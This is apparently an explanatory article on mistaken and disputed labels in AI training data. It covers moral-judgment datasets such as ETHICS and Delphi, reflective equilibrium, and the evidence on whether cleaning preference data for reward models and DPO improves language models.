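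Neither study shows whether larger pretrained models copy fewer human errors, as larger students did with the errors of small models. Burns and colleagues propose having eight- and nine-year-olds supply the labels for a strong model. A full experiment could use science questions or chess puzzles, whose answers don't depend on the annotators' opinions. Researchers would ask dozens of people to answer each question, so that they could tell which mistakes most people share. They would then build several training sets with the same number of wrong labels:

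- one person's answer to each question, mistakes included;
- correct answers, with the same number of errors spread at random;
- the answers of a small model that is as accurate as the people;
- correct answers, except where most people chose the same wrong one.

The last set could contain only as many errors as people share, which would limit the number of errors in the other sets. The researchers would train pretrained models of several sizes on each set, using more and more labels, and record the PGR and the fraction of human mistakes that each model reproduced on new questions.

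If large learners average out human errors, bigger models and more labels should reduce copying of those errors, and the first set should give results close to the second. If the sceptics are right, more labels should make models copy the shared mistakes more reliably. Bigger models might also copy people more than they copy a small model of the same accuracy, because they have been trained on so much more human writing. That would reverse the most encouraging result from the experiments with small models as teachers.

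The researchers would have to score every model against the correct answers. If they used the same annotators' labels for the test, the model that had learned the most mistakes from those annotators could get the highest score.

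## What makes a label a mistake when the labels are the standard?

The researchers studying tweets and photographs counted errors by comparing annotators' labels with answers from experts or an official key. Some tasks have no separate standard. If developers want a model to predict what people consider morally wrong, people's judgments are the standard, so it is harder to explain how a judgment could be a mistake.

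### Four kinds of standard

Tasks differ in what can overrule an annotator:

| Kind of task | Example | What can show that a label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Provable answers | How many prime numbers are there below 1,000? | A proof or calculation |
| Checkable facts | Does this scan show a tumour? | Better evidence, such as a biopsy |
| Conventions | Does someone pushing a bicycle count as a pedestrian? | The written rule, or the people who set it |
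| Preferences and moral judgments | Is it wrong to boil a lobster alive? | No agreed method |

A proof or a biopsy can show that a label is wrong, however many annotators chose it. A convention holds only because people adopted it, but an annotator can still make a mistake by breaking it. People disagree about what could show that a sincere preference or moral judgment is wrong.

Many tasks mix conventions, facts and moral judgments. In the comment example, the ban on insults is a convention, whether a reply was sarcastic is a fact about its writer, and whether a mild joke is insulting is partly a moral judgment. When the owners disagree about a label, they first need to work out which of these they disagree about.

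### Correcting an answer key by proof

In mathematics, a model can correct the experts who wrote the answers. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred problems that the research organization Epoch AI uses to test language models. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but waited for people to check them before publishing new scores. The corrected version appeared on 12 June. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the reviewers corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had contained errors. They removed 7 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier and 5 of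 the 300 in the other tiers.

The reviewers could accept a model's correction because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who produces it. Suppose an answer key states that *n*² + *n* + 41 is a prime number for every whole number *n*. Twenty experts agree because they tried every value from 0 to 39 and got a prime each time. A model replies that *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone can check the multiplication and see that the key is wrong, even though twenty experts agreed with it. The argument for a FrontierMath answer is much longer, but a reviewer can still check each step without having to trust the model.

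A model's disagreement with the answer key can reveal a mistake but doesn't prove one. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), 49 mathematicians describe writing 100 research-level questions. A language model reviewed the questions and flagged 16 possible problems, after which the mathematicians revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed three. During later testing they corrected four more answers. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. In the fourth case, the model's disagreement also led them to a faulty answer, but the model's own answer was wrong too.

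Several models can also vote on an answer. *FormInv* (2026) tested this on mathematical statements from university courses. The researchers made false versions by turning one-way claims into two-way ones, for example by changing "every differentiable function is continuous" to "a function is differentiable exactly when it is continuous". They then labelled the false versions as true. At least six of the eight models disagreed with each of the eight wrong labels, and the vote flagged none of the correct rewordings. The test was very small and used standard results that the models had probably learned. Models trained on similar material can also make the same mistake, so a vote is best used to choose which statements to check.

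Even a valid proof shows only that an answer follows from the problem as written, which may not be the problem the author had in mind. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports an audit of 50 theorems from a leading journal. People had translated each theorem into a language that a computer can check, and AI systems then looked for mistakes. They found seven papers whose theorem was false without an assumption the paper had left out, usually a trivial one, and 11 others where the mistake was in the translation. People reviewed these findings before changing anything, because someone has to judge which assumption the author took for granted.

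All these corrections were to test questions or formal statements, not training labels. Correcting FrontierMath changed how developers measure models without changing what the models had learned. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the new version and that the ranking of models stayed similar. One would expect this if the old answer key had been marking correct answers wrong for every model.

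### Facts and conventions

Few answers outside mathematics can be proved, but experts can often check them against evidence or an accepted theory. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes how physicists audited several sets of test questions. They recorded a benchmark error if the question was badly posed or the reference solution was wrong. Otherwise, they checked the model's answer themselves. They recorded a model error if the answer was wrong, and a grader error if it was right but the automatic grader had rejected it.

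In four of the sets, the physicists excluded the faulty questions. In two others they repaired what they could, sometimes just by stating a convention that the question had left out. For example, a 1 kg ball held 10 metres above the ground has a potential energy of about 98 joules measured from the ground, but zero measured from the ball's own height. Both answers are correct if the question doesn't specify where to measure from, so the physicists accepted any convention that was consistent with the question.

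Whether a label is a mistake can depend on the labelling guidelines. If the guidelines for street scenes define someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, the label "cyclist" is an error. If they don't cover the case, two annotators can choose different labels without either making a mistake. The dataset's owners can then write a rule and relabel the pictures, but the rule is their decision and doesn't show which annotator was right. If they later change the rule, some correct labels will become errors even though the pictures are the same.

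### Labels that their own authors reject

The meaning of a sentence is harder to settle by rule, because competent readers can reasonably interpret it differently. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such differences from mistakes in the VariErr dataset. The task is natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether, given one statement, a second must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

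Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labelled 500 pairs of statements. They could choose more than one label for a pair, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each choice, producing 1,933 explanations. In a second round, the same four people read all the explanations for each pair, including their own, in random order and without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave 7,574 judgments.

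Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if every annotator who chose it rejects their own explanation in the second round. The label stays if at least one of them still accepts their own explanation, even if everyone else disagrees. The test therefore doesn't require a correct answer from outside the group, and it doesn't treat a label as an error just because it is unusual.

In one pair, the first statement says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral", and one of them explained that the text gives only the lowest price. A third chose "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, and the fourth chose "entailment". In the second round, the third and fourth annotators both rejected their own explanations, which left "neutral" as the only valid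 label. Most of the other annotators had accepted the explanation for "contradiction", so a rule based on their approval would have kept a label that its author no longer believed.

Before the second round, the 500 pairs had 878 different labels, an average of 1.76 each. Based on the authors' own judgments, 129 of these were removed as errors, a rate of 14.7%. The remaining 749 labels average 1.5 per pair, so much of the disagreement remained after the errors were removed. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

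The method depends on annotators being willing to admit mistakes. Of 153 explanations for "neutral" that failed at least one of the two checks, 92 failed only because other annotators rejected them; their writers still approved them. Some of these may be errors that the writers couldn't see. The method also misses any mistake that all four annotators make and still believe is correct, so it doesn't answer the sceptics' objection about shared errors.

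Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether detectors could find the 129 errors by ranking all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision, the main score in the table, measures how close the errors are to the top of the list, and is 100 if every error ranks above every valid label.

| Ranking method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 14.7 |
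| Dataset cartography (average probability) | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Number of 100 crowd workers who chose the label | 32.5 | 35 |
| Number of the four annotators who chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| Approvals from the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

Dataset cartography, which ranks labels by the probability a model gives them during training, did only slightly better than chance. The best result in the study, a score of 50.4, came from ranking labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them and using dataset cartography only to break ties. GPT-4 found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the other annotators did, but unlike dataset cartography, it had the advantage of being able to read the explanations. More recent models might do better.

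Mistakes are difficult to tell apart from legitimate alternative labels. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most likely to be mistakes, 54 were valid, and at least 43 of those belonged to pairs with more than one valid label. Most of its false alarms were therefore legitimate alternatives, which supporters of human label variation fear that cleaning will remove.

### Moral examples chosen by agreement

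People who disagree about newspaper prices can at least check the text. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues relied on agreement for moral questions. Their dataset, ETHICS, contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. In the everyday examples, a narrator describes doing something, and a model predicts whether most people would consider it clearly wrong.

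Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases, so they had several people relabel each scenario and discarded scenarios with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For the examples about well-being, annotators ranked sets of scenarios by how pleasant each would be for a typical person from the United States. Other annotators then reranked each set, and the researchers dropped those with substantial disagreement.

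This filter suits the dataset's main purpose of testing whether a model can predict widely held moral judgments. A model that labels breaking into a building as acceptable fails this test, even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. But the filter also makes people seem to agree more than they do. Suppose that annotators agree 95% of the time on 700 scenarios and 60% of the time on the other 300, for an average of 84.5%. Dropping the 300 raises the average to 95%, even though the annotators' judgments are the same.

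The annotators came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Indian annotators who relabelled some of the examples agreed with 93.9% of the labels. This suggests that the judgments are not specific to those three countries. But the researchers had already filtered out controversial examples, so the result doesn't show how far people in India and the United States agree about the topics that were left out.

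People can also agree with every item on a list and still think something is missing. For *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), 612 annotators reviewed 100 situations, each with a list of relevant values, rights and duties. On average they agreed with the listed items 81% of the time, but 30% of the time they reported that their own perspective was missing. Many didn't say what it was, and some who did gave answers that didn't fit the categories.

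*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats disagreement over scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark as meaningful instead of as annotator error. It compares people's reasons and verdicts with a model's. It also warns that majority labels can hide minority views.

### The Delphi experiment

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, learned moral judgments on a larger scale. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained this language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, a collection they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. About 1.5 million came from one existing dataset, Social Chemistry, 21,000 came from ETHICS, and most of the rest came from two other datasets. The researchers used templates to turn the judgments into questions and answers, so that Delphi would learn to answer new questions in the same way.

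Delphi often responded sensibly to small changes in a situation. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its judgments matched the recorded ones on 92.8% of unseen examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3.

The 2021 paper described this figure as how often Delphi predicts "the correct judgment". The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes it as how often Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels. The later wording is more accurate because, if the annotators share a prejudice and Delphi learns it, each prejudiced answer that matches a test label raises the score.

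Delphi's failures were easy to find. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi classed spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors to its website got it to make racist and pro-genocidal statements, and a disclaimer appeared on the site within days. Most of the annotators would presumably have rejected those statements, so in those cases Delphi failed even by its own standard of predicting people's judgments.

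*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to Jiang and colleagues, criticized the standard itself. Jiang and colleagues had claimed that their sources represented diverse moral judgments, but the response found no evidence that the annotators differed in age, gender or social background. It also pointed out that all the source datasets drew on Reddit to some degree. It argued that even full demographic records would not easily show how much people's moral views differed.

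In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the annotators as mainly educated, white Americans, and present Delphi as a predictor of the judgments of participants in the United States. They also acknowledge that the method can reproduce prejudices that annotators share, and they release the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgments. But they still defend learning from examples, because fixed rules often conflict in real situations, as when telling the truth would hurt someone's feelings. They also argue that researchers who write the rules have to rely heavily on their own values, and that using judgments from many people reduces the influence of those values. To limit the effect of shared prejudice, they recommend combining what a model learns from examples with moral principles that people set in advance.

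### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

Jiang and colleagues took both parts of this proposal from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls suggested that a philosopher could present many people with many moral cases and look for principles that explain their judgments. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He called the rest considered judgments.

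These conditions concern how someone reached a judgment, so dataset owners can apply them without knowing the right answer. For example, they could discard labels that people gave after hours of work without a break, or labels from annotators with a financial interest in the result. To apply the conditions fairly, they would have to discard such labels whether they were common or unusual.

Considered judgments can still conflict with one another, or with a person's principles. Suppose that an annotator believes three things:

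- Boiling a lobster alive for dinner is acceptable.
- Causing an animal great pain just for a better meal is wrong.
- A lobster feels great pain when someone boils it alive, and the only benefit is a better meal.

She has to revise at least one of these. She could change her mind about the lobster, limit the principle to mammals, or look at the biology and give up the belief about pain. If she limits the principle to mammals, it no longer makes boiling a parrot alive wrong. If she can't accept that, she has to revise her views again. Rawls used "reflective equilibrium" for both this process of adjusting judgments and principles to each other and the state in which they finally fit. The process can lead someone to discard a moral judgment without comparing it to any outside truth.

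One objection is that the process makes a person's views coherent without making them correct. Another annotator with the same three beliefs might keep the judgment and drop the principle, and her views would be just as consistent. Someone who thinks that no animal's suffering matters has no conflict to resolve. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making people's initial judgments fit together doesn't give them credibility if they had none to begin with.

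Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett made a similar point about reasoning in 1980. Many people think a number that has not come up for a long time is more likely on the next throw of the dice. A nineteenth-century logic textbook even stated this as a principle. People who accept both the principle and the predictions that follow from it are in equilibrium, but they will still lose money. We can show that they are wrong by calculating the odds, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for the lobster.

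Defenders of the method reply that people should also test their judgments against everything else they know, including psychology and the strongest arguments for other views. Norman Daniels called this wide reflective equilibrium. It makes prejudices harder to keep, because someone may learn, for instance, that a practice disgusts her only because it is unfamiliar. But people still have to judge for themselves how much each argument counts, so two well-informed people could reach different conclusions.

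Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi doesn't complete this process. Its training set contains the judgments of many people, none of whom had to make the whole collection consistent or compare it with a principle.

### Five grounds for removing one label

Suppose 100 annotators read "I boiled a lobster alive for dinner". Ninety-nine label it "acceptable", and one, Ana, labels it "wrong". The dataset's owners might remove her label for any of several reasons.

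Ana may have clicked the wrong button. If she confirms this, changing the label makes the record match her judgment, and the correction doesn't require a view about lobsters. The opposite slip is harder to find. If one of the other 99 meant to choose "wrong" but clicked "acceptable", a search for unusual labels would miss the mistake because the label is the same as 98 others.

She may have lacked information. Perhaps she thinks the noise from the pot is a scream, when it is air escaping from the shell. The owners can explain this and ask her again. If she still objects because she thinks lobsters feel pain, her label should stay. The same test could change the majority's answers. British law has recognized lobsters as sentient since 2022, and some of the 99 may never have considered the evidence for lobster sentience.

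An annotator may reject her own label after reading other people's reasons, as the annotators in VariErr sometimes did. That is a good reason to remove the label if the arguments persuaded her, but a poor one if she gave way because she saw that 99 people disagreed with her. The dataset's owners can reduce this pressure by showing her each different reason once, without revealing how many people gave it.

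An annotator's label may conflict with her own principles. For instance, she may have marked boiling a crab alive as acceptable and boiling a lobster alive as unacceptable, although she sees no relevant difference between the two animals. She should then reconsider, but the conflict doesn't show which label she should change. If the dataset's owners remove the lobster label because it is less popular, they are removing it for its rarity rather than for the inconsistency.

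Rarity differs from the other four grounds because it depends entirely on what other people think. Ana's label is equally rare whether or not she read the sentence carefully, knew the facts, considered the opposing arguments and applied her principles consistently.

### Why rarity is circular

When a task has a standard independent of the labels, a label's rarity is useful evidence that it is wrong. If annotators are usually right about whether a picture shows a frog, the one person who calls it a deer is probably wrong, and the owners can check the picture. In the lobster example, the standard is people's judgments, including Ana's. The owners can't justify removing hers by citing what people think, because they would first have to exclude her from the people they count.

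Removing rare labels also changes which labels count as rare. Suppose that 100 annotators score a different act from 1 (perfectly acceptable) to 7 (seriously wrong). Eighty give it a 1, twelve give it a 3 and eight give it a 7. The owners apply a common outlier rule that removes any score more than two standard deviations from the mean.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest score allowed | Scores removed |
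|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 1.72 | 1.69 | 5.09 | the eight 7s |
| Second pass | 1.26 | 0.67 | 2.61 | the twelve 3s |

Once the owners removed the eight severe critics' scores, the twelve moderate critics' scores fell outside the limit, and the owners removed those too in the second pass. Every remaining score is a 1, so the cleaned set shows unanimous approval even though a fifth of the annotators had some objection to the act. The owners can't cite this unanimity as evidence that the 20 scores were mistakes, because they created it by removing those scores.

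The owners often don't need to delete rare labels, even for their own purposes. If they want the majority's verdict on the lobster, they already have it at 99 to 1. If they want to know how opinion is divided, as they would for training on soft labels, Ana's label is part of the answer. Her label would distort the result only if her view were rarer among the people the model is meant to represent than among the annotators. Better sampling or weighting would correct that, but it would have to apply to the common labels too.

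Rarity can still help the owners choose which labels to recheck when they can recheck only a few, because unusual labels may be more likely to contain slips. But once they have rechecked a label, its rarity shouldn't affect whether they keep or change it.

### Settling a disputed removal

The evidence that could settle a dispute over Ana's label depends on what the owners want the model to learn. If they want it to predict the judgments of a particular group of people, the label is an error only if it misrepresents what Ana thinks. They can show her the relevant facts and the arguments on both sides, then ask her again. They should change the label if she withdraws it and keep it otherwise.

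The owners should put the same questions to a random sample of the 99, without telling anyone which answers are common. Otherwise, only the unusual labels get a second check, and the majority will seem more certain than it is. VariErr avoided this problem because its annotators reviewed every explanation. Some people change their moral judgments without learning anything new, so the owners should also ask some annotators again without giving them new information. If 5% of those annotators change their answers, a similar rate among the people who read the arguments would not show that the arguments had persuaded anyone.

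If the owners want the model to learn what is right, they need a moral argument as well as evidence about annotators. They might decide, for example, to remove any label that treats people's race as a reason to value them less, however many annotators agree with it. Rawls's method would allow this, because it lets a principle overrule a widespread judgment. The owners should write the principle down before looking at the labels and apply it equally to common and rare ones. Critics can then challenge the principle, which they can't do if the owners present the removal as a correction of random mistakes.

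The owners can test any proposed reason for removing Ana's label by imagining the numbers reversed, with 99 people objecting to the lobster dinner and one approving of it. A slip or a false belief about screaming lobsters would still be a reason to remove her label. If the owners would now keep it, they were removing it because it was rare.

Some disputes will remain after all this. Ana and the other 99 may know the same facts, understand each other's arguments and still disagree. More labels would show how common each view is, but not which one is right. The owners would then have to keep both answers or choose whose judgment the model should follow, a choice that jury learning requires them to make openly.

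## Does cleaning preference data improve language models?

Few developers can investigate labels one at a time, as the owners of the lobster judgments could. A company that trains a chatbot on 160,000 preference pairs is more likely to run a program over the whole set, remove or reverse the labels the program flags, and see whether the chatbot improves. There is no set of known correct preferences to check the labels against, so the evidence that cleaning works depends on who or what judges the finished model.

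### How one pair trains a reward model

A reward model gives each response a score. The Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the scores of two responses into the probability that an annotator will prefer the first:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores, and only the difference between them affects the probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%.

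The training penalty is again −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the recorded preference. Suppose the first response answers the user's question and scores 2, and the second ignores it and scores 0. The penalty is 0.127 if the annotator chose the first response, but 2.127 if they clicked the second by mistake.

The reversed pair also affects the model about seven times as strongly. The slope of the penalty, which equals 1 − *p*, determines how strongly a pair moves the scores. The correct label pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.12, while the reversed label pushes them together with a strength of 0.88.

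The better response still gets the higher score as long as more than half the labels are correct, as in the earlier examples of averaging. When annotators reverse 10% of similar pairs at random, training settles at a 90% probability that the better response is preferred, which is a lead of 2.2 points. With 30% reversed, the lead shrinks to 0.85 points.

Most experiments on cleaning use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. It defines a response's score as

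*β* × ln(probability under the model being trained / probability under its starting version)

where *β* is a constant, and applies the same penalty. A reversed pair then directly makes the language model more likely to write the worse response relative to the better one.

### Why annotators disagree

Studies of cleaning preference data usually test on HH-RLHF, a set of preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's models and chose between two responses at each turn. In one part of the set, they asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one, but the published set lists the less harmful response as preferred.

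*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the recorded preferences with the scores of eight high-performing reward models. All eight agreed with the label on 37% of the pairs, only one to three agreed on 19%, and none agreed on 7%. In one pair where none agreed, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The response recorded as preferred suggested asking the dog, and the other suggested a bed and some toys.

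The researchers then sampled 160 pairs, with equal numbers from four levels of agreement, and had three new annotators judge each one. These annotators could answer "both are good" or "both are bad", options that the original annotators did not have, and they explained their answers. Fleiss' kappa ranged from fair (above 0.2) to moderate (above 0.4). Yeh and colleagues examined three kinds of problem pair and identified the causes:

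| Cause | New annotators and all eight models opposed the label | Both responses bad | New annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the original annotator | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question that depends on the user's tastes | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good response | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
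| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Clear mistakes were common only where every reward model opposed the label. When the new annotators disagreed with one another, it was nearly always because they wanted different things from a response or applied different thresholds when judging it. For example, if a user asks for travel advice and gets one response about shopping and another about a zoo, reversing the label would not make it more correct.

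### Flagged labels and wrong labels

A more recent estimate appears to show that almost half the labels in some preference sets are wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran confident learning on five well-known sets. Confident learning is the detector that uses a separate threshold for each class.

| Set | Original judgment | Samples | Flagged |
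|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm in a response | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Score for one response | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Score for one response, from GPT-4 | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Choice between two responses | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit comments) | Choice between two responses | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These figures are the shares of labels that the method flagged as suspicious, and nobody checked how many of those labels were wrong. In the ten test sets described earlier, the same method flagged many labels that turned out to be right.

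The kind of judgment may also explain much of the difference between the sets. The HH-RLHF total is exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, so Pan and colleagues probably split each pair into two samples, one labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected". Correct labels would then look wrong when, for example, a mediocre response was labelled "preferred" because its rival was terrible.

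Suppose response quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two responses in each pair are independent, and annotators always choose the better one. A response of quality *q* then has a probability *q* of being preferred. A detector given only *q*, without the other response, would assign 25% of the labels a probability below one half, though all of them are correct. Confident learning would still flag 11%, even with its stricter threshold, which here is two thirds for both classes. The problem does not arise when annotators score each response separately, as they did for HelpSteer.

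A low share does not prove the labels are right either, because a detector would miss an error that annotators have in common, such as consistently scoring long responses as more helpful.

### Ways to clean preference pairs

One method uses the reward gap, which is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. Developers train several reward models on the set, average their gaps, and treat the pairs with the smallest gaps as errors. The reversed pair above has a gap of −2. But these models have trained on the same labels, so they may have memorized some of the errors.

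Voting avoids this by using public reward models that other teams trained on other data. Each model that scores the rejected response above the chosen one counts as a vote against the label. Developers can act on a majority of votes or only on a unanimous one. They can also use a general-purpose language model such as GPT-4o to score both responses.

Probabilistic reweighting keeps every pair but gives less influence to doubtful ones. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapt Dawid and Skene's method, with the language model in place of the other annotators. They estimate the probability that a recorded preference is correct as

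*w* = *pη* / (*pη* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *η*))

where *p* is the model's probability for that preference and *η* is the annotator's estimated reliability. The training penalty becomes

−*w* ln *p* − (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *p*)

and the annotator's new reliability is the average *w* of all the labels that person gave. For the reversed pair, *p* is 0.12. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, *w* is 0.55, and the strength of the push falls from 0.88 to 0.43. If the reliability is 0.6, *w* is 0.17 and the strength is only 0.05.

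In Cao and colleagues' formulas, *w* is greater than *p* whenever the annotator is right more than half the time. A very low *w* therefore greatly weakens a pair's push toward the recorded preference, but it does not turn training toward the other response, as they say it does. The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by a language model, by up to 7.0 percentage points. It cannot correct an error that most annotators share, because the model learns to predict that error and *w* stays high.

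SelectiveRM, a related method from Pan and colleagues, matches labels to the model's predictions for similar responses. Each match carries a penalty that rises with the distance between the responses and with the disagreement between label and prediction. At each step, the method matches only a set fraction of the labels, such as 80%, and ignores those with the highest penalties. After the researchers reversed 20% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM cut the reward model's mean squared error on the original test labels from 0.089 to 0.057. This evaluation did not rely on a language model to judge the results, but it tested the method on artificial errors.

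### PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Eight of these are versions of the reward gap, voting and GPT-4o methods that either remove the flagged pairs or flip them, which means swapping the preferred and rejected responses. Two more ignore the labels and keep only the 6,000 prompts with the most complex or most varied topics. The other three use a difficulty ratio,

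perplexity of the response given the prompt / perplexity of the response alone

where perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt did not help to predict the response.

Yeh and Li used DPO to train Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, on the original and cleaned versions of four preference datasets. They then scored the models' responses with a reward model that had not been used in the cleaning. The table shows the change in average score after cleaning.

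| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, remove | +0.11 | +0.08 | +0.61 | −0.85 |
| GPT-4o, flip | −0.24 | −0.12 | −0.57 | −1.21 |
| Reward gap, remove | +0.33 | −0.22 | +0.16 | +0.03 |
| Reward gap, flip | −0.75 | +0.01 | −0.19 | −1.30 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | +0.28 | −0.06 | −3.05 | −1.30 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | +0.84 | −0.09 | −3.12 | −1.14 |
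| Majority vote, remove | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| Majority vote, flip | +1.01 | −0.08 | −3.14 | −1.05 |
| Complex prompts | +0.72 | −0.11 | +0.72 | +0.01 |
| Varied prompts | +0.77 | −0.20 | +0.86 | +0.17 |
| Difficulty, remove | −2.03 | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.68 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | −0.18 | −0.12 | +0.79 | +0.24 |
| Difficulty gap, flip | −0.67 | −0.04 | −1.09 | −1.01 |

Only 22 of the 52 results are improvements. The only method that helped on all four sets was removing the pairs in which a majority of six reward models scored the rejected response higher. The figures for the reward gap and the difficulty gap are also somewhat too favourable, because Yeh and Li tried removing or flipping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result.

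The benchmark's other measure looks much more favourable, but it sets a low standard because it counts ties. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o compare the cleaned and uncleaned models' responses to 200 test prompts, and counted how often the cleaned model won or tied. This win-tie rate was above 50% in 45 of the 52 cases. However, two equally good models that each win 40% of the comparisons and tie the rest both have a win-tie rate of 60%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping by majority vote gave a win-tie rate of 55% while the average score fell from 6.3 to 3.2. The 2024 study of HH-RLHF reported a win-tie rate of up to 77% for its own cleaning method, with GPT-4 as the judge.

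Yeh and Li tested majority-vote removal with eight training algorithms, including DPO, and it raised the average score in 30 of 32 cases. Keeping only complex prompts raised it in 25. Results varied more when they changed the language model. Across five models, majority-vote removal always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it helped in only five of ten cases on the other two datasets. The tables include no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

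### Removing a pair or flipping it

Five of the methods come in two versions, one that removes the pairs and one that flips them, which allows 20 direct comparisons in the table. Removal scored higher in 16 of them.

Flipping assumes that the other response is better, which is often false. If both responses are harmful, the flipped pair still trains the model to produce one of them. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs flagged by the majority vote and found that many had poor prompts. Some users only greeted the model, and others asked for product descriptions without giving any information about the products. Removing such a pair removes the poor prompt, while flipping it may only make a correct label wrong.

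The exceptions partly fit this explanation. On HH-RLHF, flipping the label worked better than removing the pair when all six reward models scored the rejected response higher. Clear mistakes were most common among these pairs, and flipping the label corrects such mistakes.

These findings also make the benefits of removal harder to interpret. Choosing prompts by complexity or variety, without considering the labels, improved the scores on three of the four sets. Some of the gain from majority voting may therefore come from better prompts rather than fewer wrong labels. Yeh and Li compared each cleaned set with the full original but not with a random subset of the same size, so their results don't show how much each effect contributed.

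### Skywork-Reward-V2

A much larger project had more success with flipping. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data, and language models extended those judgments to the rest.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. A language model described each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good response would need. Annotators then verified a sample using search engines and other language models, but had to make the final decisions themselves. In each round, the team trained a reward model and tested it on the verified pairs. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs. For each pair it got right with confidence *p*, they retrieved 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, so 70% confidence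 meant three pairs. Several language models labelled the new pairs after reading similar examples that people had already judged.

The second stage used no new human labels. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on only the verified pairs. One filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language models. The team also tried flipping the labels on the discarded pairs.

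To check the filter, they asked people to judge random samples of the pairs it kept and the pairs it flipped:

| Filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8B reward model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27B reward model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
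| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

This may explain why flipping worked for Liu and colleagues but usually failed in PrefCleanBench. If people agree with 60% of the flipped labels, 40% are wrong, and by the earlier rule for random errors, about 25 flipped labels provide as much information as one clean label. At 92% agreement, about 1.4 are enough. The two older models came from the same company, and combining them made almost no difference, as one would expect if they made similar mistakes.

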